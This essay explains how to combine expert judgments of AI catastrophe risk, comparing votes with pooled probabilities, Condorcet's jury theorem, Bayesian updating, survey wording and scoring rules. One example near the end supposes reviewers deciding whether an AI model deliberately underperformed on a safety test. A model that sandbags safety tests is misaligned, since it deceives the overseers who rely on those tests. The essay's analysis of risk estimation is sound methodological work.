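# Pooling probabilities or counting votes: how to combine judgments of AI catastrophe risk

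## Two ways to combine judgments about AI catastrophe

Some of the people who build advanced AI believe it could kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, while others in the field think that very unlikely. An AI catastrophe is an event, caused by AI, that reaches a stated level of harm, such as the death of 10% of all people within five years, or human extinction. No such event has happened, so there is no past rate to use, and governments, journalists and researchers ask groups of informed people instead. They can ask each person a yes-or-no question and count the answers, or ask each person for a probability and merge the numbers into one. The same group, with the same opinions, can look alarmed under one method and relaxed under the other. There are also several formulas for merging probabilities, and their results can differ by a factor of four.

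Both kinds of judgment reached the public in 2026. In July, employees of AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that now has 1,171 signatures. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatories on the day it came out, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

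That is a one-sided head count, because the organisers published no tally of employees who saw the text and declined to sign. It also doesn't record probabilities, so people who put the risk at 2% and at 60% could both sign.

The other kind of judgment came in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), publicly agreed, saying "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). According to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), Hubinger considers the current risk low, so the worry is about future systems.

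Maxwell's headline turned Hubinger's "more than 10%" into "10%", which matters when combining Hubinger's view with other people's. "More than 10%" is a lower bound that fits both a person at 11% and a person at 70%, so no one can average it with other estimates. Strictly speaking, Hubinger voted yes on whether the probability is above 10%, so the estimate is somewhere between a probability and a vote.

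### Credences, odds and a panel of five

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives everyday examples. Its author strongly believes in being alive, is fairly confident of living until the next conference, and is less confident that the talk there will go well. Credences about AI catastrophe are also degrees of belief, not measurements. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for arriving at these estimates.

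Odds express the same belief on a different scale. They are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p), and going back, p = odds / (1 + odds)

So 20% is 0.2 / 0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. Odds show large differences between probabilities that look similar as percentages. Credences of 1% and 0.1% are less than one percentage point apart, but their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 999, about a tenfold difference. The same happens near 100%. Scribner reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, or odds of 9,999 to 1, which is about a hundred times the odds at 99%.

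Philosophers and statisticians call the merging of credences opinion pooling. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define a pooling function as a rule that takes in everyone's probabilities and gives back a single set for the group. They mention the combining of yes-or-no opinions too, but as a separate subject with its own name, judgment aggregation. Three pooling rules come up constantly in discussions of AI risk:

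- The mean adds the credences and divides by the number of people: (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n. This is linear pooling with equal weights.
- The median is the middle credence once they are in order. With an even number of people it is usually the point halfway between the middle two.
- The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability: odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then p = odds / (1 + odds). Taking the ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds comes to the same thing, which is why some writers speak of averaging log-odds. For a yes-or-no event this is geometric pooling.

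The mean and the geometric mean also come in weighted versions, for groups that want to give some members more say.

Dietrich and List illustrate the problem with three climate experts who give probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to a rise in global temperature. The mean and median are both 0.5. The geometric mean of odds also gives 0.5, because 0.3 and 0.7 are equally far from 0.5. The choice of formula would hardly matter if all panels were like this.

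Panels on AI catastrophe don't look like this. Suppose five people estimate the probability that, before 2100, AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of all people within a five-year period. Their credences are 0.1%, 1%, 6%, 20% and 60%. Suppose also that each votes honestly, saying yes to "the probability is at least X" exactly when their own credence is at least X.

| Credence | Odds | "More likely than not" | "At least 10%" | "At least 5%" |
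|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 (1 to 999) | no | no | no |
| 1% | 0.0101 (1 to 99) | no | no | no |
| 6% | 0.0638 (3 to 47) | no | no | yes |
| 20% | 0.25 (1 to 4) | no | yes | yes |
| 60% | 1.5 (3 to 2) | yes | yes | yes |
| Result | | fails, 1 to 4 | fails, 2 to 3 | passes, 3 to 2 |

The mean is 87.1 / 5, or 17.4%. The median is 6%. The product of the five odds is about 0.000000242, and its fifth root, the geometric mean of the odds, is about 0.0475. Converted to a probability, that is 0.0475 / 1.0475, or 4.5%.

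The geometric mean of the five probabilities themselves, rather than of their odds, is 3.7%. The geometric mean of the five probabilities that the event does *not* happen is 78.5%, so the two results add up to only 82.2% instead of 100%. Dividing 3.7% by 82.2% corrects this and gives 4.5%, the same answer as the geometric mean of the odds.

The three answers are far apart because the methods respond differently to extreme judgments. The two most worried members contribute 16 of the mean's 17.4 points, and the two least worried together contribute about 0.2. If the member at 0.1% dropped to 0.001%, the mean would still be 17.4%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 4.5% to 1.9%. If the member at 60% rose to 90% instead, the mean would rise to 23.4% and the geometric mean of odds to 6.4%. The median would stay at 6% in both cases, and no vote in the table would change. Whether a group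 should want its answer to change in these cases depends on what its members know and how they came to know it.

Votes can also conflict with pooled probabilities. This panel votes against the claim that the risk is at least 10%, although its mean credence is 17.4%. It votes, three to two, that the risk is at least 5%, although its geometric pool is 4.5%. A newspaper could accurately report any of these results.

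The five people are invented, but a spread like theirs isn't unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses a 2023 survey of AI researchers as a comparison. Among the 1,321 people who answered that survey's question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

### Will it happen, how probable is it, and what should be done?

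In June 2023, four AI researchers debated in Toronto over a resolution that Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* gives as "AI research and development poses an existential threat." A person could agree with that resolution for at least three different reasons.

They could mean that the catastrophe will happen, a claim about the future that will eventually prove true or false. On this reading, only the panel member at 60% would say yes, and even that member would be far from sure.

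Or they could mean that the catastrophe is probable enough to count as a threat. This is a claim about how likely the event is, but the resolution doesn't specify how likely is enough. Three members would say yes if the threshold were 5%, and all five would if any chance at all were enough. So the panel could vote 1 to 4 or 5 to 0 on the same sentence without any member changing their mind about AI.

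Or they could mean that somebody ought to do something about it. Probabilities alone don't settle that. Two people could both put the risk at 6% and disagree completely about policy, because one thinks a 6% chance of mass death justifies halting development and the other thinks a halt would cause more deaths by delaying medicines. Conversely, the members at 1% and 60% might both want independent safety tests, since the burden of testing is small compared with the harm it guards against.

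Pollsters can ask about concern and remedies separately. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of American adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. On remedies, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, but only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Concern doesn't translate into a probability, because a person can reasonably be very concerned about a 2% chance of everyone dying.

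*Pacing the Frontier* is mostly about what to do. Its only firm commitment is a request to a government, and the phrase "a real risk" leaves the size of the risk open. The signatories' comments show that people with quite different views signed it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a deadly race in which people must coordinate to survive. Both count equally in the total number of signatures. Hubinger's figure, by contrast, is about probability, and someone could accept it and still not know which policy to support.

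### Severity and date come before the arithmetic

People who all give a probability may still be estimating different events. These estimates are often called "p(doom)", and as Scribner explains, some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hinton's 10% to 20% alongside Amodei's 25%. Hinton's number is for human extinction, while Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", so an average of the two would not be the probability of any particular event.

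*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that "doom" can cover. Extinction means no humans are left alive, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify. Irreversible collapse means people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means humanity loses any meaningful influence over its long-term future, with no realistic way to regain it, which could happen even if people are healthy and rich. The three can overlap. The probability that at least one of them happens is at least as high as the probability of extinction alone, and it may be much higher.

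Suppose someone gives 3% to extinction, 4% to an irreversible collapse with survivors, and 8% to permanent disempowerment without either of those. They could sincerely report a p(doom) of 3% if doom means extinction, or 15% if it means any of the three. If a panel includes this person without first settling the definition, its result will depend on which one they had in mind.

Using different time periods distorts the combined result at least as much. Three people might all think that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction each year, if humanity has survived until then. One reports the risk over five years, which is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Another reports 9.6% over ten years, and the third reports 63.4% over a century. The mean of their answers is 26%, and someone who saw only the three numbers would think the experts were deeply divided.

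The Anthropic researchers who spoke up in September didn't use the same outcome or time frame either. Coxon wrote of everyone dying by the end of the decade, a little over four years away. Hubinger's time frame was ten years. Samuel Marks, who works on how people can supervise very capable AI, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and said it could come in the next few years. Only Hubinger gave a probability, so there was nothing to pool. If all three had given one, the probabilities would still have needed sorting by outcome and time frame.

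Conditions attached to estimates cause the same problem and are easier to miss. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that month, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. To turn this conditional belief into an overall probability of losing control, one would also need his credence that people will build superintelligence that way and a probability for all the other ways of losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki rule out combining estimates directly when they rest on different conditions, time horizons or definitions of the outcome.

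Sometimes a mismatched estimate still supports a bound. If extinction counts as things going really, really badly, and the dates match, then Amodei's 25% implies a credence in extinction of at most 25%. But that credence could be 24% or 1%, and a pooling formula requires a specific number.

The solution is to define the event before asking for its probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 272 experts a common severity scale and a five-year horizon. The 2023 question to AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%, specified a severity but no date. Two careful respondents could therefore give probabilities of different events, one thinking about 2035 and the other about the next thousand years.

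## What a yes-or-no vote can be right or wrong about

The case for counting votes goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved what is now called Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem applies to a group voting yes or no on a question that has a correct answer. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller group's, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) lists two further assumptions, that the voters share an interest in getting the answer right and that each of them votes honestly.

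For 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, h) × 0.6^h × 0.4^(101 − h), for h from 51 to 101

Here C(101, h) is the number of ways to choose which h voters are right. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, give the answer as 0.979, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. With 11 such voters, it would be right 75% of the time. This is because a coin that lands heads 60% of the time can easily give more tails than heads in 11 tosses, but rarely does in 101. When voters are only slightly better than chance, the group must be much larger. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority is right only 58% of the time with 101 voters and 74% with 1,001. The theorem also implies that if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be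 right. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

None of this applies unless the question has a correct answer. According to List and Goodin, the basic premise of the epistemic approach to voting is that some fact, independent of the voting procedure, makes one answer correct. We call this fact the vote's truth target. List and Goodin contrast the epistemic approach with the procedural approach, on which the right outcome is whatever a fair procedure produces. On the procedural approach a majority can't be mistaken, so its being right isn't evidence of anything.

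In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann respond to a common objection to jury theorems, that political questions have no correct answer. They argue that the real problem is often an ambiguous question. A presidential election might ask who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Each question could have a correct answer, but the ballot doesn't specify which one voters should address. Dietrich and Spiekermann make a similar point about Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union in a handbook chapter also titled *Jury Theorems*. Asking voters whether they "prefer" to remain invites them to state a preference, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" invites a judgment that could be false. The actual ballot used "should", which voters can read either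 way.

The Munk debate's resolution that AI "poses an existential threat" is at least as ambiguous. A yes vote could express a prediction, a judgment that the risk is serious, support for some policy, or only the view that the evidence supports concern. Different facts would make each of these true, if it can be true or false at all.

### "It will happen"

The prediction has the clearest standard of correctness. Before 2100, either AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of all people within a five-year period or it doesn't, and people alive then will be able to check. A prediction of human extinction is also either true or false, though no one would be left to confirm it if it came true. The answer is hard to know in advance. Today's evidence may be compatible with both outcomes, so even a panel that interpreted it perfectly could be wrong.

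Pollsters ask questions close to this one. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Someone who puts the chance at 20% has no obvious reason to call extinction likely, even though 20% is an enormous risk.

Voters on such a question are probably right more often than wrong on average, because catastrophes are rare and most people predict that they won't happen, but this is the wrong kind of competence. Suppose that 101 experts each give the catastrophe a 10% probability, and that 10% is exactly the right response to everything anyone knows. Each of them thinks "no" is nine times as likely to be correct as "yes", so each votes no. (Game theorists call this sincere voting, which *Sincere Voting in Large Elections* (Acharya and Meirowitz, 2014) defines as voting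 for the alternative the voter thinks more likely.) The vote is 101 to 0 against catastrophe, and a newspaper could accurately report that the experts unanimously predict it won't happen.

The newspaper's readers don't learn from the vote that the experts put the probability at 10%. The result would have been just as unanimous if every expert had put it at 0.01%, or at 49%. The missing information matters more over several questions. If the group votes on ten unrelated dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, it votes no ten times, but the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

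Applying Condorcet's theorem carelessly makes this worse. Each expert has a 90% chance of being right, well above the 50% that the theorem requires. Putting 101 voters and 90% into the formula gives a chance of error below one in a trillion. The real chance of error is 10%, because the voters are not independent. They will all be wrong if the catastrophe happens and all right otherwise.

A version of the jury theorem described in Dietrich and Spiekermann's encyclopedia entry handles this case correctly. It lets voters be worse than chance in some circumstances, provided that good circumstances are at least as likely as equally bad ones. Larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones, but their reliability cannot exceed the probability that the circumstances lead voters towards the truth, plus half the probability that they push neither way. For the experts at 10%, the circumstances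 lead them to the truth whenever no catastrophe is coming, so the limit is 90%. A single expert is already that reliable, so adding the other hundred does not improve the result.

In their handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a general form of this difficulty, which they call the problem of incredible truths and trace to the philosopher David Estlund. A climate panel may easily recognise that global temperature will rise, but it will struggle to recognise a rise of exactly 2.3 degrees, even when that is true, because the evidence fits nearby figures just as well. Similarly, someone who ate 139 corn flakes at breakfast would find that exact number hard to believe. When voters must choose between a very specific claim and an alternative that covers everything else, they will nearly always reject the specific claim, whether or not it is true.

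An AI catastrophe with a stated severity and deadline is specific in this way. It may also be improbable for other reasons, such as the absence of any precedent, but the effect on a vote is the same. Stating the exact harm and date is good survey practice because it makes probability estimates comparable, but each added condition can only lower the probability of the event, which pushes more people towards an automatic no.

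A majority vote can be right less often than the average voter. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals and laypeople whether the market price of each of 90 twentieth-century artworks was above or below $30,000. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above that line, but the majority of the professional panel got such works right only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive pieces are rare and leaned towards a low price, which is sensible for one person. But a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter, so it outweighs what each of them noticed in the painting.

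Prelec and colleagues proposed asking people how they expect others to vote, then choosing the answer that turns out more popular than the group predicted. On the artworks, this lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%. It wouldn't change the verdict of the unanimous experts, who all vote no and presumably expect each other to, so neither answer would be more popular than predicted. The verdict should stay the same, because the method picks the answer that best fits the available evidence, which is no when the probability is 10%.

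### The risk is serious, the evidence supports concern, the policy is right

People who vote yes on AI risk often mean something weaker than a prediction, perhaps that the risk is serious. An early YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. Respondents were reporting their own concern rather than making a claim about AI, so an honest answer is true whatever AI turns out to do. The poll could still be wrong about how many people are concerned.

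Voters asked whether "the risk is serious" have to supply their own threshold if the question doesn't state one, even though the statement sounds more factual than "I am concerned". Someone who puts the risk at 2% and counts anything over 1% as serious will vote yes, while someone who puts it at 6% and has a threshold of 10% will vote no. Both can be right by their own standards, although the second thinks catastrophe three times as likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann's entry covers votes like these, where the correct answer can differ from voter to voter, and describes theorems according to which the majority tends to find what is true for most voters. Here, that would be whether the risk exceeds most voters' own thresholds. A politician might well want to know this, and voters are in a good position to get it right, but it is a fact about the voters as much as about AI. Stating a threshold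 in the question gives all voters the same correct answer, but it creates some new problems.

A yes might instead mean that the evidence supports concern. Prelec and colleagues suggest making such a question explicit by beginning it with "Given current evidence, is it more likely or not that". A vote is then right or wrong about how well the evidence supports the claim. The 101 experts who vote no are correct even if the catastrophe happens, because the evidence at the time made it unlikely.

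Condorcet's theorem is most useful when people vote on what the evidence supports. A group that shares misleading evidence will be wrong together when predicting an outcome, but voters judging what that evidence supports go wrong only if they misread it. Adding voters adds attempts to interpret the same evidence, and some of their mistakes can cancel out. How many cancel depends on how differently the voters think. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that voters also share concepts, methods and hypotheses, so a hundred researchers who learned the subject from the same few teachers may misread a result in the same way.

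Later events won't show whether the voters were right, however, because an outcome doesn't establish how likely it was. "Supports concern" also needs a standard, just as "serious" does. If it means the evidence makes catastrophe more likely than not, the experts who put the risk at 10% vote no, and the vote again leaves out their estimate. If it means the evidence doesn't rule catastrophe out, they all vote yes, along with almost everyone else.

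Finally, a yes may endorse a policy. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults in March whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI; 13% said yes, 74% said no, and 13% gave no opinion. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* defends treating some such votes as attempts to find the policy that best promotes the public good. On that view, a large majority is very likely to pick the better of two policies if voters are on average slightly better than chance at picking it and each follows their own judgment instead of a faction.

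Whether there is a fact about which policy is better depends partly on whether values can be correct. Even if there is such a fact, it is hard to check, because a country that regulates and avoids disaster can't observe what would have happened without the regulation. Voters also have to judge how great the danger is, what the policy would do about it, and what is worth giving up. Someone who judges the danger well can still be bad at judging the policy's effects, so it is hard to say whether voters choose the better policy more often than chance.

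Policy questions avoid the problem with unanimous predictions. An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% has to vote no on "it will happen" but can vote yes on "developers should have to pass independent safety tests". That yes vote reflects the 10% along with the expert's opinions about testing, costs and government, so an outsider can't infer the 10% from it.

### Using votes as evidence

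An outsider can start with their own credence that a catastrophe is coming and update it on the votes, rather than adopt the majority's answer. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, worked out how far the votes should move that credence using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a credence on new evidence.

Suppose each voter receives a private signal, such as the result of their own experiment. The signal is right 60% of the time, whether or not a catastrophe is coming, and each voter simply reports it. A yes is then one and a half times as likely if a catastrophe is coming (60%) as if it isn't (40%). So each yes multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1.5 and each no divides them by 1.5. A yes and a no cancel, and only the difference between them matters:

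odds after the vote = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^m

Here p is the reliability of the signals and m is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes. If the outsider starts at 1%, the odds before the vote are 1 to 99. A 56 to 45 vote for yes gives m = 11, and 1.5¹¹ is about 86.5, so the odds rise to 86.5 to 99. That is a probability of about 47%, so the outsider should still think a catastrophe slightly less likely than not, even though most of the experts voted yes.

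| Vote among 101 people | Margin | Probability after, starting at 1% | Probability after, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 50 | 1 | 1.5% | 60% |
| 54 to 47 | 7 | 15% | 94% |
| 56 to 45 | 11 | 47% | 99% |
| 57 to 44 | 13 | 66% | 99.5% |
| 62 to 39 | 23 | 99% | over 99.9% |

A margin of 12 would be enough to pass 50%, but with 101 voters and no abstentions the margin is always odd. If the signals were right only 51% of the time, List calculates that the required margin would be 115. Even if all 101 voters said yes, the probability would be about 36%.

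This may seem to contradict Condorcet's result that a majority of 101 such voters is right 98% of the time. But that 98% is the chance that the majority detects a catastrophe if one is coming. The outsider wants the chance that one is coming if the majority says so. Imagine 10,000 possible worlds, with a catastrophe coming in 100 of them. The majority votes yes in about 98 of those 100. It also votes yes by mistake in about 2% of the other 9,900, which is roughly 208 worlds. So someone who knows only that the majority voted yes should put the probability at 98 out of 306, or 32%. (It is 47% after a 56 to 45 vote because many of the mistaken majorities are narrower than that.)

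In List's formula only the margin matters, so a vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0. In practice one shouldn't believe this. If 1,000 people had signals that were right 60% of the time, about 600 would vote yes if catastrophe were coming and about 400 if it weren't. A result of 507 to 493 would be very surprising either way, and the natural conclusion is that the signals are much less accurate than that. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, drop the assumption that the voters' reliability is known and find that the size of the group then matters as well as the margin.

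The formula changes again if catastrophe is harder to recognise than safety. List shows that the margin alone no longer determines the result once the two reliabilities differ. Suppose voters say yes 30% of the time when catastrophe is coming, much like the art professionals facing an expensive painting, and 10% of the time when it isn't. Each yes then triples the odds of catastrophe, while each no only multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78. A vote of 25 to 76 against catastrophe would raise the outsider's probability of catastrophe from 1% to about 98%, despite the majority voting no, because 25 yes votes would be very surprising if no catastrophe were coming.

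Numbers that large depend on the voters having separate evidence, and people who think about AI risk mostly don't. They read the same test results, incident reports and essays. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, describes Dietrich and List's result that if all voters rely on a few unreliable sources, even a huge crowd can be no more reliable than those sources. In the extreme case, all 101 voters repeat the conclusion of a single report that is right 60% of the time. A unanimous yes then multiplies the odds by 1.5 only once, so the outsider should raise their probability from 1% to 1.5%.

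A more basic obstacle is that the calculation works only if people vote according to their signals, whereas people answer an ordinary question according to their beliefs. Suppose all 101 voters share the outsider's starting credence of 1%. A signal pointing to catastrophe raises a voter's credence only to 1.5%, so a voter who is asked whether a catastrophe is coming will honestly say no. Everyone gives that answer whatever signal they received, and the outsider learns nothing. With signals of this quality, a voter's answer depends on the signal only if their starting credence was between 40% and 60%. Outside that range, the signal isn't strong enough to move them across 50%.

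Standard voting models avoid this by assumption. Acharya and Meirowitz explicitly rule out starting credences so strong that voters with opposite signals would vote the same way. In a survey about catastrophe, starting credences that strong are normal. The survey could ask people to set aside their starting credence and report only which way their own evidence points, but few people could separate that evidence from their general outlook.

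Voters may also have a strategic reason to vote against their signals. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that it may not be rational for everyone to vote honestly, even if they all want the group to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty. The juror's vote matters only if the other eight split four to four, which would mean that four competent people think the defendant is innocent. This makes the juror less sure, so the juror votes to acquit. If all nine reasoned this way, they would acquit someone they all thought guilty. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) notes that most models assume that everyone who votes follows their signal. That assumption is reasonable for opinion surveys, which decide nothing directly, but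 less safe for an expert panel whose majority can trigger a pause in AI development.

### When a yes-or-no question is good enough

Yes-or-no questions are quick to ask and easy to count, and anyone can answer them, including people who can't tell a 3% risk from an 8% one and would only be inventing a number. Voting in secret also keeps people's judgments from influencing each other. *Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) reports that when people share their votes before a final count, those in the minority switch sides more often than those in the majority, so the majority grows whether or not it is right. Sharing numerical estimates first often doesn't prevent this. Open letters with public lists of signatories can have the same effect.

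According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, majority voting is also the best available rule when the voters are independent and equally competent and the two answers start out equally likely. If competence varies and the organisers know by how much, they can weight each vote by the logarithm of that voter's odds of being right. A voter who is right 90% of the time then gets about five and a half times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time.

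Some questions about AI come close to meeting these conditions. Suppose reviewers must decide whether a model deliberately did badly on a safety test, and about half of such suspicions have proved correct in the past. If the reviewers examine the records separately and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a 56 to 45 vote is about 99% likely to be right.

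## What a probability estimate can be right or wrong about

The law of large numbers does for numerical estimates roughly what Condorcet's theorem does for votes. It works best when people guess a quantity that someone can later measure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report on the first three rounds of LEAP, a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts about AI from a panel of 339 experts. One question asked what share of US electricity AI will use in 2030, and the median answer was 7%. Suppose the true share turns out to be 9%. Each guess then has three parts:

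guess = true value + shared bias + individual error

The shared bias is the amount by which experts of this kind are wrong on average. The individual errors are what is left over, so they average to zero across everyone the institute could have asked. If these errors are independent and have a standard deviation (a typical size) of 5 percentage points, they typically shift the average of n guesses by about 5 / √n points. That is 0.5 points with 100 experts and 0.05 points with 10,000. As the group grows, its average approaches the true value plus the bias. If the shared bias is zero, statisticians call the guesses unbiased, and the average approaches the true value.

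The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems uses the same law to prove part of Condorcet's theorem. As the number of voters grows, the share of correct votes converges on each voter's chance of being right. If that chance is 51%, the share ends up near 51%, which is enough for a majority. Adding experts does not correct an average in this way, because if they guess 2 points too low on average, the average of a million guesses will also be 2 points too low. However, unlike a verdict, which is either right or wrong, an estimate that is 2 points off may still be good enough for planning power stations.

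None of this applies directly to the probability of a single event. An expert who expects AI to use 7% of US electricity can add that it might be anywhere from 4% to 12%, and we can later check the guess against the true figure. If the same expert gives a 7% probability to an AI catastrophe before 2100, that number already expresses their uncertainty, and nobody will be able to look up the true probability in 2101 to check it.

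The law of large numbers still applies to the credences, but it guarantees only that the mean of a large sample will be close to what such people think on average. The panel of five in the first section had a mean credence of 17.4%. If someone recruited thousands more people with the same spread of opinions, the mean would stay very close to 17.4%, whether or not those people knew anything about AI.

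Even what people think can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, describes an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. When the question asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Surveying more people would make both medians more precise but would not bring them closer together. At least one wording must bias the answers, but no one can tell which one, or by how much, without saying what the right answer would be.

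### What would make 10% the right answer?

One candidate is the outcome, counted as 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. Credences can't go above 1 or below 0, so their average can equal the outcome only if everyone is certain of it. By this standard, a group is biased if even one member has doubts. We can still ask whose credence was closest to the outcome, but the law of large numbers gives no reason to expect the average to approach it.

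Another candidate is an objective chance, a fact about the world like a fair die's 1 in 6 chance of landing on four. Asteroid impacts come fairly close to this. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones, and can estimate how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe.

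It's much less clear that an AI catastrophe has a chance in this sense. Whether one happens depends on what companies, governments and engineers decide over many years. If the present state of the world already determines those decisions, the chance is 0 or 1, and estimating it is the same as predicting the outcome. If it doesn't, the chance changes whenever someone makes an important decision, and experts who answer in March may be estimating a different number from those who answer in November. Either way, there is only one trial, so nobody can observe the chance.

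A third possibility is that 10% is right if the available evidence supports 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a story in which Sherlock Holmes says the probability of catching a suspect on a stakeout is exactly two-thirds. The suspect is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and neither he nor Holmes knows which one. Holmes can predict everything else the suspect will do, so in a sense the jewel's location has already settled the result. Two-thirds is still the right answer for someone who knows only what Holmes knows.

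This target makes the best sense of what experts do when they estimate AI risk. It also gives a reason to average their estimates, because people's separate misreadings of the evidence can partly cancel out, as they can in votes on what the evidence supports. But it's doubtful that evidence this thin supports only one probability. Two sensible people could look at all of it and one could settle on 1%, the other on 10%.

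Experts also don't all have the same evidence. Suppose two people start at 10%, and each then learns something different that justifies raising their credence to 25%. If the two discoveries are independent, together they support a probability of 50%. Averaging the two credences gives 25%, which is far too low given the combined evidence.

Calibration, the last candidate, is a property of a long series of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if about 10% of the events they call 10% likely happen, about 20% of the events they call 20% likely happen, and so on. Anyone can check this, but it reveals little about a particular forecast. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, someone who gives a 10% probability to an AI catastrophe and to each of 99 football upsets will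 have an excellent record at 10% if ten of the upsets happen, even if the evidence supported a probability of only 0.01% for the catastrophe.

### How scoring rules grade a forecast

A scoring rule compares a stated probability with what happened. Let p be the stated probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common rules are:

- The Brier score is (p − x)². A perfect forecast gets 0 and the worst possible one gets 1.
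- The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. A perfect forecast gets 0, and worse ones get negative scores with no lower limit.

| Forecast | Brier score, no catastrophe | Brier score, catastrophe | Log score, no catastrophe | Log score, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
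| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.51 |

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real credence. If a forecaster's real credence is q, their expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on what the forecaster says, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Simpler rules can fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the distance between p and x. A forecaster with a credence of 10% would then expect a penalty of 0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p, or 0.1 + 0.8p, and would do best to answer 0%. This loses the same information as when an expert with a credence of 10% votes no on "it will happen".

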